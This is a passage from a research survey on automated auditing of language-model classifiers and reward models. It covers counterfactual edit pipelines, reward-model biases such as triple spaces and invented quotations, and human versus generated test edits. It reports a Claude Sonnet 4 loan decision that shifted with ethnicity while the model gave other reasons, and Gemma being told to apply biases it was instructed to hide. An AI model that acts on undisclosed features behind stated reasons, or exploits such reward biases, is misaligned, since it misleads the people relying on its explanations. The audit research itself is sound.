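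| Spanish ability | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 |

The total includes several versions of the same discovery. The hiring results, for example, include six versions of gender, which differ in whether the edit changes a pronoun, a first name or a phrase such as "male Director". Nearly all the findings concern gender, race or religion, which any auditor would have tested. It is still useful that a system found them without being given a list of features to test, and that the effects were in the same direction as in Karvonen and Marks's audit. The hiring effects were smaller than the largest gaps in that audit, which fits its finding that written reasoning shrinks the race gap.

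One pair of loan applications shows how the reasoning can adapt to the decision. In both, the applicant is a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud, and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Claude did not give ethnicity as a reason in either answer.

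About a third of the findings have published 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though they passed such a strict test. The intervals were probably calculated with a method meant for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing. In the invented example, that method gives an interval from about −0.8 to 7.8 points, while one that uses the pairing gives 1.5 to 5.5.

The evidence for the three new features is weaker than for gender and race. Only QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers, for a job that did not ask for Spanish. To find out whether the model was rewarding language skill or a sign of ethnicity, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four other models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had effects close to zero. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by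 0 to 2.5 in the rest. They took this to suggest that ethnicity plays a part. However, none of these effects was statistically significant after correction, and the follow-up did not test QwQ.

The formality result may partly reflect other changes made in the edits. In the published example, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one wants a vacation that will let "my family and me" recharge. The rewriter added a family along with the formal tone, and a loan officer might well respond to the family.

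The new features also did not generalize well to other tasks. Formality had no significant effect on hiring, and Spanish had none on loans or admissions. Proficient English had a 21.5-point effect on hiring, but 79% of the model's answers cited it, so the pipeline did not count it as a finding.

### Features that the model admits to using

That exclusion is deliberate, and it removes most of what the pipeline detects. Before testing, another language model reads the audited model's ordinary answers and drops any feature cited as a reason in more than 30% of them. The pipeline later applies the same limit to the pairs in which the decision flipped. On loans, 99 features had a significant effect on QwQ-32B's decisions, but the pipeline dropped 96 because the model cited them too often, leaving three findings.

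Some of the largest effects disappear in this way. In hiring, living near the job raised the interview rate by 20 points in one test, and a statement about being willing to learn raised it by 18. The classifier relies on both, and 18 points is a surprisingly large effect for one sentence that anyone can add to a résumé. Dropping these features makes sense for an auditor who wants to know where written reasoning is misleading, but an auditor who wants to know what the classifier relies on should keep the full list.

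A short list of findings therefore does not show that a model is unbiased. Grok 4.1 Fast had only three findings across the three tasks, partly because it mentions demographics so often. When the feature was whether a university applicant seemed to belong to a minority, Grok mentioned this in 67.5% of its ordinary answers and GPT-4.1 in 6%. Of the 30 features flagged in at least one other model, the pipeline dropped ten for Grok because Grok mentioned them and 17 because their effects were not significant.

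The filter agreed with two human readers in 84 of 100 cases. Most of its errors came from treating a passing mention as a reason. This affected Grok more than the other models, because Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant to the loan.

### Repeated runs and planted biases

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan audit of Gemma 3 12B five times with different random seeds. All five runs found an effect of gender, four found an effect of English proficiency, four found an effect of formal tone, and only two found an effect of minority ethnicity. Each effect had the same direction in every run that found it. A single run is therefore decent evidence that the features it flags affect the model's decisions, but it can easily miss others.

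They also took nine features from the hiring task and regenerated the edits with three different seeds. Each effect kept its direction, and its size typically varied by about 0.6 points, but for one gender feature the three estimates were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2. The pipeline had flagged four of the nine features in its main runs but not the other five, which included willingness to relocate and skill with equipment. On this model the unflagged features had slightly larger effects on average, 2.0 points compared with 1.6, so the flagged features are not necessarily the most influential.

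A direct test of detection used Gemma 3 27B with biases planted through its instructions. The biases covered 20 features from the loan task, each planted in both directions. The model had to follow the bias and never mention it in the secret version, and explain that it was using the feature in the open version. The pipeline should flag the secret biases and drop the open ones.

The system was right in 74 of the 80 cases (92.5%). It correctly dropped all 40 open biases and caught 34 of the 40 secret ones (85%). It missed the other six because the filter mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the feature.

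Even the 85% was measured under favourable conditions. The secret instructions told the model always to approve one version and always to reject the other, which is a much stronger effect than in the real findings, where the groups differ by only a few points. The 20 features also came from the pipeline's own list. The experiment therefore shows that the later stages work on strong effects, but not how often o3 fails to think of a feature.

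### Proposing features from the scores

A proposer that is given only the inputs has no evidence of which features affect a model's output. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) also give their proposer the audited model's outputs. They audited Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a standard ranking at the time, on synthetic questions about 20 topics, such as debugging, dreams and conspiracy theories.

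For each question, six open language models write answers and the reward model scores them. The proposer then receives several answers to the same question in order of score and lists features that are more common at one end of the ranking. It is not told that the scores come from a reward model, because that might lead it to repeat biases described in its training data. The scores it receives are also inverted, which steers it towards faults in the answers that the reward model ranked highest, because those appear to be the worst.

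A reward model ought to prefer some features, such as accuracy, so a preference alone is not a bias. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the reward model's preferences with those of a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for a human reader. For an attribute A, R(A) is its average effect on the reward, the same quantity that Reber and colleagues measure. J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with A to the version without it, with a tie counting as half. A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the attribute raises the reward on average but the judge prefers the answer without it more often than the answer with it.

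The evolutionary search starts with up to 64 candidates per topic and tests them on a small batch of questions. It discards those with the weakest results and keeps the 16 that best combine a high R(A) with a low J(A). A language model then writes four variations of each survivor, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, ten candidates go on to a stricter test with new questions and three rewriters from different companies.

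The researchers then removed duplicates and anything that did not seem undesirable to a person, both by hand. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen questions, ten of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of these. Each range covers the results from the three rewriters.

| Attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge prefers it (%) |
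|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.0 to 1.3 | 2 |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Events that never happened | 1.1 to 1.3 | 8–18 |
| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's own consciousness | 0.6 to 1.0 | 11–12 |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.5 to 3.2 | 17–26 |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 0.1 to 1.9 | 21–57 |

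The first three are clearly faults. The fourth is more debatable because, in a reply about contrails, some readers would find the advice kind and others patronising. For the last, one rewriter's edits barely changed the reward, and another's produced answers that the judge slightly preferred. It still counted because the test required significance for only two of the three rewriters.

The criterion also excludes some clear dependencies. Adding "Hope this helps!" to the end of an answer about Python raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter. The phrase still failed the criterion because the judge showed no preference for or against it, although a developer would surely want to know that a stock phrase raises the reward. The criterion would also exclude a fault that the judge favors as much as the reward model does.

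### From typos to triple spaces

The triple spaces are the strangest feature the search found. A person would probably not have suspected them, and they did not occur in the sampled answers. The search reached them in three steps from an answer that contained a typo.

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6 |
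| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3 |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. The search kept them because the judge almost always rejected them, and a candidate only has to do well on one of the two goals. A procedure that kept only attributes with a positive effect on reward would have dropped typos at the start. The reward estimates in this table come from small batches. The final test, on 256 questions, found an effect of 1.0 to 1.3.

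Wang and colleagues then tried triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect on the reward ranged from +2.4 for people seeking support for a conspiracy theory to −3.7 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive in 11 topics and clearly negative in seven, mostly ones that call for code, mathematics or careful prose. The average over the 20 topics is only about 0.07, so an audit that pooled them would have found almost no effect. Similarly, bulleted lists had no effect on a broad mixture of questions but raised the reward by 2.3 when the user asked for a how-to guide.

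The search can also describe a dependency too narrowly. After seeing that unsourced quotations raised the reward, the researchers generalized the attribute by hand to specific but invented details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.5, about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge preferred the responses containing them in only 16% of pairs.

An experiment to test whether repeated rounds helped compared five rounds, three rounds and a single large batch, each testing 320 attributes per topic. The five-round search found the strongest and most varied biases overall. But each version was run only once, and only six topics produced any results, so the evidence for its advantage is suggestive at most.

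### What the proposer overlooks

In a separate experiment on recall, Wang and colleagues checked whether the first step would propose a bias they knew was present. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used an ordinary reward model in both roles, raising the score of every answer with the attribute by a fixed amount in one role and lowering it by the same amount in the other. They then added random noise to represent all other influences on a score.

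With the opening phrase, they varied the amount of noise. The proposer often named the attribute even when noise almost hid its effect on the scores. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because if the scores contained little information about the attribute, the proposer must have been partly guessing, and an eager opening is easy to guess.

The share of sampled answers that contained the attribute mattered much more. Success was highest when the sample included a fair number of answers with the attribute and without it, and fell when the attribute was rare or almost universal. Each data point comes from only ten trials, but the pattern makes sense because a proposer that compares answers needs examples of both kinds. The system has to find rare features in the later rounds, as it did with the triple spaces. The experiment did not test those rounds, so the whole system's recall is unknown.

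*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what the search left out. It tested five reward models, including the one that Wang's team audited, for biases the researchers had chosen in advance. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Length also affected all five. The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

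The 17 candidates include neither length nor plain expressions of doubt. Length was very unlikely to appear, because the rewriters were told to keep it roughly constant and the search avoided attributes that required major changes. Fein and colleagues also used different questions, mainly on mathematics and general knowledge, where answers are right or wrong. The lists overlap on flattery. The search found that the reward model favours responses that tell a believer in a conspiracy theory that vigilance shows "responsible skepticism", and Fein and colleagues found a bias towards agreeing with the user.

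BiasScope, another system from 2026, combines the two approaches to find biases in models that judge answers. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, people supply a few known biases, such as length and position. A language model then inserts these into answers and uses the judge's errors to propose related biases.

### Training the proposer on the results

All these systems leave the model that proposes features unchanged when its guesses fail. *RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, uses the failed guesses to train that model, which it calls the explainer. The explainer is a small language model that reads two answers and lists features that might explain why a reward model scored one higher.

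The explainer first learns from 4,825 explanations by GPT-4o. It then proposes several features for each of 4,000 further pairs of answers, and a rewriter tests each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Features that pass both tests become examples of good explanations, and an equal number of the others become examples of bad ones. Further training on these examples makes the explainer more likely to produce good explanations. It can then explain a new pair without any edits to the answers.

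The experiments covered three reward models and three explainers. Before the training on test results, 25% to 40% of the proposed features passed both tests. Afterwards, 38% to 48% did, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. The improvement is consistent, but the tests are easy to pass, because any change in the expected direction counts, however small. If scores moved up or down at random after each edit, half the features would pass each test and a quarter would pass both.

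To find biases, *RewardExplainer* keeps only features from pairs in which the reward model disagreed with a human preference. It uses human labels where Wang's team uses a judge model. This identified six biases in one reward model: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details back, widening the scope of the question, sounding decisive, and adding precise figures for uncertainty. The two versions of a response can differ by a single word, as in the published illustration of decisiveness, where "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

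The researchers then used the biases to retrain three reward models. They added each bias to answers that people had already rejected, so that the models would learn not to reward it. Accuracy on a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models rose by 8.5, 7.6 and 1.0 points. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it by 6.0, 4.6 and 0.6 points, so the discovered biases account for at most about three points of the improvement.

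## Dependencies that people fail to anticipate, and those that generators miss

Few researchers have checked which dependencies people think of testing, so it is hard to know whether anyone would have tested triple spaces before a search found that they raise a reward. Wu and colleagues came close to such a check with a user study of Polyjuice, in which people probed a classifier with their own edits and then had to predict its behaviour on new ones.

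### What people learn from their own edits

The participants were 13 graduate students with experience in explaining models, and they worked with the duplicate-question classifier. In each round, a student saw a pair of questions, the classifier's prediction, and a SHAP importance score for each word. The student wrote up to ten edits of the pair (six on average) and saw the prediction for each. The student then predicted the classifier's output on six edits of the same pair from other sources.

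Two of the six were random Polyjuice edits. Two were Polyjuice edits that a program had picked because their effect contradicted the importance scores: either the prediction changed a lot when a word rated unimportant was changed, or it barely changed when a word rated important was. Two graduate students outside the study, who had access to the classifier, wrote the last two by hand and tried to make them equally surprising.

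The participants were wrong 45% of the time on the program's picks, only slightly better than chance. The handwritten surprises also caused many errors, but writing them for 20 question pairs took 1.5 to 2 hours of expert work. An independent rater thought a native speaker was likely to have written 95% of the program's picks and 85% of the handwritten ones. The experts had sometimes resorted to ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences to create surprises.

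The students' edits suggest why they did so badly. 84% of the edits changed a word whose importance score was in the top 15%. Even after seeing the effect of replacing a word, students could not always predict the effect of a different replacement. One student replaced "help" with "play with" in "How do I help a friend who is in depression?", and the classifier no longer predicted a duplicate. The student expected the same result from replacing "help" with "find", but the classifier still predicted a duplicate.

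The 45% figure overstates how badly people understand a classifier in general, because the program chose edits that contradicted scores the students had just read. Those scores may also have drawn the students to the high-scoring words, and the study had no group that worked without the scores. The study measured only failures to predict an output, but given where the students made their edits, it is reasonable to infer that people would also fail to test the feature in a real audit.

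The Polyjuice analysis of negation has a similar gap. Wu and colleagues suggest that manual analysis might not cover all three forms of negation ("not", "n't" and "no"), but nobody tested negation by hand for comparison. Their analysis began with one pair of sentences, about a woman holding a baby by a window. The model labelled "This woman isn't looking out the window" a contradiction and "This woman is not looking out the window" neutral, so an analyst who stopped there would have blamed the contraction. Over many pairs, "not" and "n't" flipped predictions about equally often, and replacing a word like "the" with "no" flipped them more than twice as often. Because of that result, Wu and colleagues varied the subject of the sentence. The model called "Ten women are looking out the window" a contradiction and the version with "More than one person" an entailment, though both should be neutral.

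### What human editors change

Published collections of human edits show people's habits more directly. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, used word lists to sort the label-changing edits in three datasets. The table shows the percentage of edits in which people added or removed each type of word. One edit can count in several rows.

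| Type of word | Sentiment | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotive words | 98 | 18 | 55 |
| Gender words | 11 | 79 | 21 |
| Identity terms and slurs | 3 | 15 | 23 |
| Negation | 75 | 10 | 16 |
| Hedges | 39 | 1 | 13 |

The word lists gave the right answer in 89 of 100 cases that the researchers checked. The sentiment figures are high partly because film reviews are long, so an editor has to change several sentences. For sexism, the edits only turned sexist texts into acceptable ones, usually by removing mentions of women, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". Such edits are a good test of whether a classifier responds to gender words, but they would rarely expose one that overlooks sexism expressed without such words.

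Human editors also reuse the same few words. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly individual words predicted the label in a set of film reviews and crowd workers' edits of them. "Great" predicted a positive review with a z-score of 19.4, and "bad" predicted a negative one with a z-score of 16.9. When a machine that drew on other people's reviews made the edits, the scores were 11.2 and 10.5. A classifier that knows only the most common words of praise and blame would therefore do rather well on the crowd workers' edits.

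### When editors change one relevant feature of two

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how narrow edits can harm a model trained on them. In their example, a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can turn this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three".

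Suppose every editor flips a sentence's label by changing only the verb. Any number in the sentence stays the same while the label changes, so within these pairs the number carries no information about the label. The same is true of any spurious feature that the editors leave alone, which is why training on edits can remove shortcuts. But it is also true of a relevant feature that nobody edited, so the training cannot distinguish the two.

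Joshi and He formalize this with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a fixed average, plus random noise. Least-squares training gives the weights

w = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[xy],

where x is the list of features. A small version has three features: whether the verb matches, whether the number matches, and something spurious. Let each have an average of 1 when y = 1 and −1 when y = −1, with independent noise of variance 1, and let an edit move a feature to the corresponding place in the other class. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on new data in which the spurious feature is pure noise.

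| Training data | Weight on verb | Weight on number | Weight on spurious feature | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 88 |
| Originals and edits to both relevant features | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 92 |
| Originals and edits to the verb only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 84 |

Editing only the verb gives a worse model than editing nothing, because losing the number hurts more than dropping the spurious feature helps. This ranking would reverse if the spurious feature pointed to the wrong label in the new data. The model trained on originals would then be right only 72% of the time, while the one trained on verb edits would still be right 84% of the time. Joshi and He prove more generally that such edits make a model worse when the edited features carry a small enough part of the relevant signal.

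They then looked for the effect in Kaushik's crowdsourced edits of inference pairs. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of that type and of other types. The baseline was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Changed quantities | Negation |
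|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but mixed in more types of edit, accuracy on pairs from another dataset rose. On a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, training on replaced words alone improved accuracy on every type of edit, including changed quantities, where it rose from 61.0% to 70.8%.

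This helps to explain why Huang and colleagues found no advantage in training on crowd edits over the same number of ordinary pairs. Adding the edits did improve on training with the 1,700 originals alone, but it added less variety than new pairs would have. The ordinary set contained about 60,200 different four-word sequences, and the edited set about 42,500. Joshi and He found that edits beat ordinary pairs only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

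The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Sentences containing "no", "not" or "n't" were already more likely to be contradictions in the original data, and adding the edits increased that likelihood. On pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, Joshi and He measured 63.3% accuracy after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edits. They classified only about 3% of the inference edits as negations, so a type of edit that people rarely make can evidently still leave a strong pattern in a dataset.

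None of these results directly measures how many features editors forgot. A minimal edit repeats most of the original text, so even very inventive editors would produce fewer distinct phrases than people writing from scratch. For some tasks, the familiar features are the ones that matter. Sen and colleagues found that replacing part of the training data with human edits raised a BERT model's macro F1, a score that weights both classes equally, from 0.56 to 0.66 on an unfamiliar sexism dataset, although the model did worse on data like its training data.

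### Assuming the likeliest reading

An editor can also miss a dependency by misjudging who wrote the text. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) imagine a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. The reviewer's opinion of the product should not matter, so an auditor asks for versions in which the reviewer has the opposite opinion and everything else is the same.

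In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. A straightforward reviewer writes in a positive tone about a product they like and a negative tone about one they dislike. A sarcastic reviewer sounds positive about a product they dislike and neutral about one they like. Given a review with a positive tone, an editor will assume that the writer liked the product, which is right nine times out of ten, and rewrite it in a negative tone. If the writer was sarcastic, the correct counterfactual is neutral in tone. An editor who goes by the most likely reading will never write that version, so a classifier that marks neutral reviews as unhelpful would pass the test.

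In symbols, let Z be the opinion and x the review. The editor first settles on the most probable opinion,

z* = argmax P(Z = z | X = x),

and then writes the edit as if z* were certain. Mouli and colleagues prove that a model trained on such edits can remain sensitive to Z, because the edits cover only part of the range of texts that a change in Z could produce. Their suggested remedy is to give editors several plausible contexts for each text. The argument is a theorem with an invented example, and they ran no experiment on how often real editors do this. It applies equally to a language model that settles on one reading before rewriting.

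### Showing editors other texts

Dixit and colleagues built CORE to make edits more varied. A retriever searches millions of sentences for ones that resemble the original but probably have a different label, and GPT-3 uses words from them to edit the original. To test whether the retrieved sentences also help human editors, they had people edit 200 inference pairs, either with three retrieved sentences on the screen or with none.

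Dixit and colleagues conclude from examples like the following that people who see retrieved text rely less on negation and antonyms. In one original pair, the first sentence is "You never call" and the second says that the person rarely calls. An editor who saw no retrieved text changed "rarely" to "always", while an editor who saw some wrote "You run up a big bill on your phone calling me!"

Their measurements support a weaker conclusion. An index of overlapping word sequences fell from 0.313 without retrieved text to 0.092 with it, and the edit distance rose from 0.484 to 0.765. They say the overlap index compares each edit with its original. If so, both results show only that the assisted editors changed more of the text. The two groups of editors also differed. Crowd workers wrote the unassisted edits but did poor work with the retrieved sentences, so computer science graduate students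 wrote the assisted ones. The apparent preference for negation among unassisted editors is therefore an impression from examples. It arose even though the instructions told both groups not to rely on negations and antonyms.

When GPT-3 edited inference pairs without retrieved text, about 15% of its edits were negations and 23% replaced a single word. When CORE gave it retrieved words to use, those shares fell to 7% and 12%. The edits were more varied with retrieval, but about 40% of a sample of CORE's edits were faulty. An auditor could mistake any of these for an error by the classifier.

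### Kinds of dependency that people miss

These findings and those of the automatic searches suggest five kinds of dependency that hand-made edits are likely to miss, though only some of the evidence comes from observing people.

| Kind | Example | Evidence that people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of wording | "No woman is looking" flips an inference model far more often than "is not looking" | Inferred; nobody tested negation by hand for comparison |
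| Low-level formatting | Triple spaces between words raise a reward | Inferred from how odd the feature is |
| Features that matter only in some contexts | Bulleted lists raise a reward when the user wants a how-to guide, but not on a broad mixture of questions | Inferred; an audit that averages over topics would hide the effect |
| Visual features without a common name | The attributes that StylEx found by following a classifier of retinas | Inferred; people can describe such features only after seeing the edited pictures |
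| Relevant changes that the model ignores | "Help a friend" becomes "find a friend", and the model still predicts a duplicate | Measured; a participant who had already edited "help" predicted the wrong output |

An auditor who looks for flipped predictions will miss edits that should have flipped the prediction but didn't. Hand-made contrast sets avoid this problem when the editor decides on the correct label first. The editor can then recognise the error, but may not choose to edit the words that would reveal it.

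### What generators miss

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their generator, Polyjuice, can miss complex or context-dependent changes because it lacks knowledge of the subject. For instance, it may change the verdict at the top of a review but leave a complaint near the end that no longer fits. This is their judgement, and they did not measure how often it happens. They also note that the eight control codes don't cover every kind of change, and that the training pairs make some edits more likely than others. In some contexts, Polyjuice produces negative words slightly more often than positive ones.

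They worry that a person working with a generator may accept its suggestions too quickly, stop thinking of others, and so miss the same dependencies the generator misses. This risk is plausible, but the user study did not test for it.

A proposer that reads a sample of data may overlook whatever the sample lacks. In the recall experiment described earlier, a language model was least likely to name a feature of answers when almost none or almost all of the sampled answers had it. General knowledge can partly make up for this. For example, a model reading 30 résumés may well suggest gender even if no résumé mentions it. It is less likely to suggest a defect that one company's file converter introduced into 2% of the inputs, which would not be on any list of social biases.

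Possible dependencies that a proposer never thinks of are the hardest to count, because an experimenter has to think of them instead. The planted-bias test of the yes/no pipeline, for example, could not count them because its features came from the pipeline's own list. Better evidence comes from giving one system's finished work to another system and counting what else the second one finds. Researchers have done this with tools that combine people and generators.

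### People steer and models propose

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, in which a language model writes test cases and people judge whether they are valid. People can judge a test case at a glance but are slow to write one. The model can quickly write hundreds, though many are invalid.

With AdaTest, a person begins by writing a few tests on a topic, each an input with an expectation such as "this should not be negative". AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which generates between 25 and 150 more. AdaTest runs the new tests through the audited model and ranks them by how badly the model fails. The person looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics. AdaTest puts these tests into the next prompt, with the worst failures last, where they influence GPT-3 most. Each round therefore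 moves towards inputs that interest the person and that the model handles badly.

One participant testing a sentiment classifier started from "This is not good", which the classifier gave no chance of being positive. The participant then accepted a series of suggested sentences that the classifier rated as increasingly likely to be positive, until it was 94% confident that "I didn't think the eggs were very good" was positive. The classifier also failed on small changes in wording, labelling "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral.

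Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing. Each worked on eight tasks of eight minutes, testing either Microsoft's sentiment service or the word predictions of GPT-2, and began with four tests that the model passed. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Only one participant found fewer failures with it, on one task and by a single test. In two of the same topics, the original CheckList study had reported error rates of 4% and 0% for the Microsoft service, so a low error rate on templates can be weak evidence that a model has few failures.

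A further 24 people without technical training looked for acceptable political statements that a content-moderation model would call toxic. Half identified as progressive and half as conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. With AdaTest they found about ten times as many failures per minute as with an interface that only displayed the model's prediction as they typed. They used the simple interface for five minutes and then AdaTest for ten, so practice may explain some of the gain. Other raters confirmed their statements twice as often when they wrote from their own political perspective as when they wrote from the other side's, so people still needed to know the subject when using the generator.

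Both studies counted failures, which don't by themselves show what a classifier relies on. If a classifier labels "I am a racial minority" negative, an auditor has to compare that sentence with a near-identical one, as with "like" and "liked", to find out which word is responsible. AdaTest is good at supplying such variants, but it was not designed to measure their effects.

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that AdaTest gives the person too little control. It asks GPT-3 for tests similar to the existing ones without showing what counts as similar, so the person cannot steer the suggestions towards a particular area. They also expect the suggestions to lack diversity, because text from language models does not adequately represent the real world's diversity. Their version, AdaTest++, lets the person request tests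 in plain language, shows all topics as a tree with the numbers of passed and failed tests, and adds a "not sure" option for when the right answer is debatable.

AdaTest++ gives less experienced auditors reusable prompts based on the strategies of six researchers, who were observed at work and had each studied the social effects of algorithms for at least seven years. These experts mostly started from what they already knew. One remembered research showing that models handle negation badly, others tried stereotypes about religion or gender, and one made positive sentences gradually less positive until they became hard to classify. Starting from prior knowledge is an efficient way to find known weaknesses again, and it fits the idea that people overlook features that have not caused trouble before. In a later study, practitioners using AdaTest++ found failures in 26 topics across two commercial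 models, some of them rarely reported before. It is unclear from this count alone whether they would have found fewer with AdaTest.

There is firmer evidence that AdaTest, in which a person and GPT-3 search for failures together, misses some of them. Ribeiro and Lundberg had used it to test and repair a duplicate-question classifier on six concepts, such as the handling of synonyms, until they had trouble finding further failures. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) tested the repaired classifier with their own system, CoDev, and quickly found about five more categories of failure for each concept, with many examples in each.

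CoDev trains a small local model on a person's labelled examples of one concept and compares it with the full classifier. It prompts GPT-3 to generate new examples on which the two disagree, and the person labels these. Every label corrects one of the models, so the person spends little time on cases that both already handle. The cycle ends when the generator can no longer find disagreements.

This search can recover from a misleading start. In one simulation, the first ten examples were product reviews in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative. Training the classifier on 50 more reviews with the same bias slightly lowered its accuracy on an unbiased test, to 80.7%. Using CoDev instead raised it to 94.5%. A strong classifier stood in for the user, so the labels may have been more consistent than a real person's.

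In a pilot with four real users, three of whom knew nothing about AI, one tested a sentiment classifier on sentences about Islam. The classifier handled all the user's own examples correctly, but the first round of suggestions showed that it labeled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative. Over later rounds, the suggestions became more complex, and all four users eventually reached sentences they could not decide how to label.

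CoDev can still miss a failure when the local model and the full classifier make the same mistake, because it looks for disagreements between them. Khani and Ribeiro reduce this risk by sometimes sampling cases where the two models agree. All three tools relied on GPT-3, which is far weaker than current language models, so the gains over manual testing may be different today. A stronger generator would probably propose more varied inputs, but a person would still have to recognise which are fair tests.

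## Checking that a generated edit is valid

Suppose a rewriter makes 500 edits meant to preserve the correct label, but 50 accidentally change it. A perfect classifier correctly changes its output on those 50, but the auditor records an error rate of 10%.

The same bad edits can flatter a poor classifier. Let q be the share of edits that change the correct label by mistake. Let f be the share of sound edits on which the classifier changes its output, and s the share of mistaken edits on which it does. The auditor then measures a flip rate of

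(1 − q)f + qs.

Suppose 10% of the edits change the true label (q = 0.1). A perfect classifier flips its prediction on all of these edits and on none of the sound ones (s = 1, f = 0), so its flip rate is 10%. A second classifier relies on the irrelevant feature and flips on 4% of the sound edits, but it flips on only half of the edits that change the true label. Its flip rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%, so it looks better than the perfect classifier.

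An edit can also rewrite more than it needs to, read unnaturally, or change a second feature along with the target attribute. Each fault needs its own check, because an edit can pass any one check and fail the others.

### What the label flip rate leaves out

Papers on generated edits usually report a label flip rate. In the iFlip experiments, Wang and colleagues calculate it as

LFR = (1/N) Σ 1[M(xᵢ) ≠ M(x̃ᵢ)],

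where M is the audited model, xᵢ is an original, x̃ᵢ is its edited version, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so the rate cannot show whether a prediction should have changed.

That suits iFlip's purpose, but using the rate to filter edits for an audit hides the model's errors. If 100 edits all change the correct label and the model changes its prediction on 60 of them, an auditor who keeps only those 60 "valid" edits discards all 40 errors and concludes that the model made none.

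Sometimes the new label can be calculated, so nobody has to judge it. *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) has a model alter medical exam questions so that a different answer becomes correct. One question asks for the loading dose of heparin, a blood thinner, given a target concentration of 0.5 units per millilitre and a volume of 60 millilitres per kilogram. The model changed the patient's weight to 100 kg, which makes the dose 60 × 100 × 0.5 = 3,000 units, the answer the edit was meant to make correct.

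In another question from the same test, the model changed the patient from a 24-year-old man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same. The researchers classed this edit as invalid because it had not produced the target answer. An auditor testing whether the model responds to the patient's sex could still have used the edit.

### People and judge models as labellers

Most labels cannot be calculated, so a person or a judge model has to supply them. *Truth or Twist?* also reports a "label flip rate", but bases it on a judge's label for the edit and the dataset's label for the original. Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. Five models from the Qwen and Llama families edited news articles, sentences from film reviews, and inference pairs, using two prompting methods. Ninety native English speakers then labelled 45 edits for each combination of generator, method and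 task, with at least two people labelling each edit.

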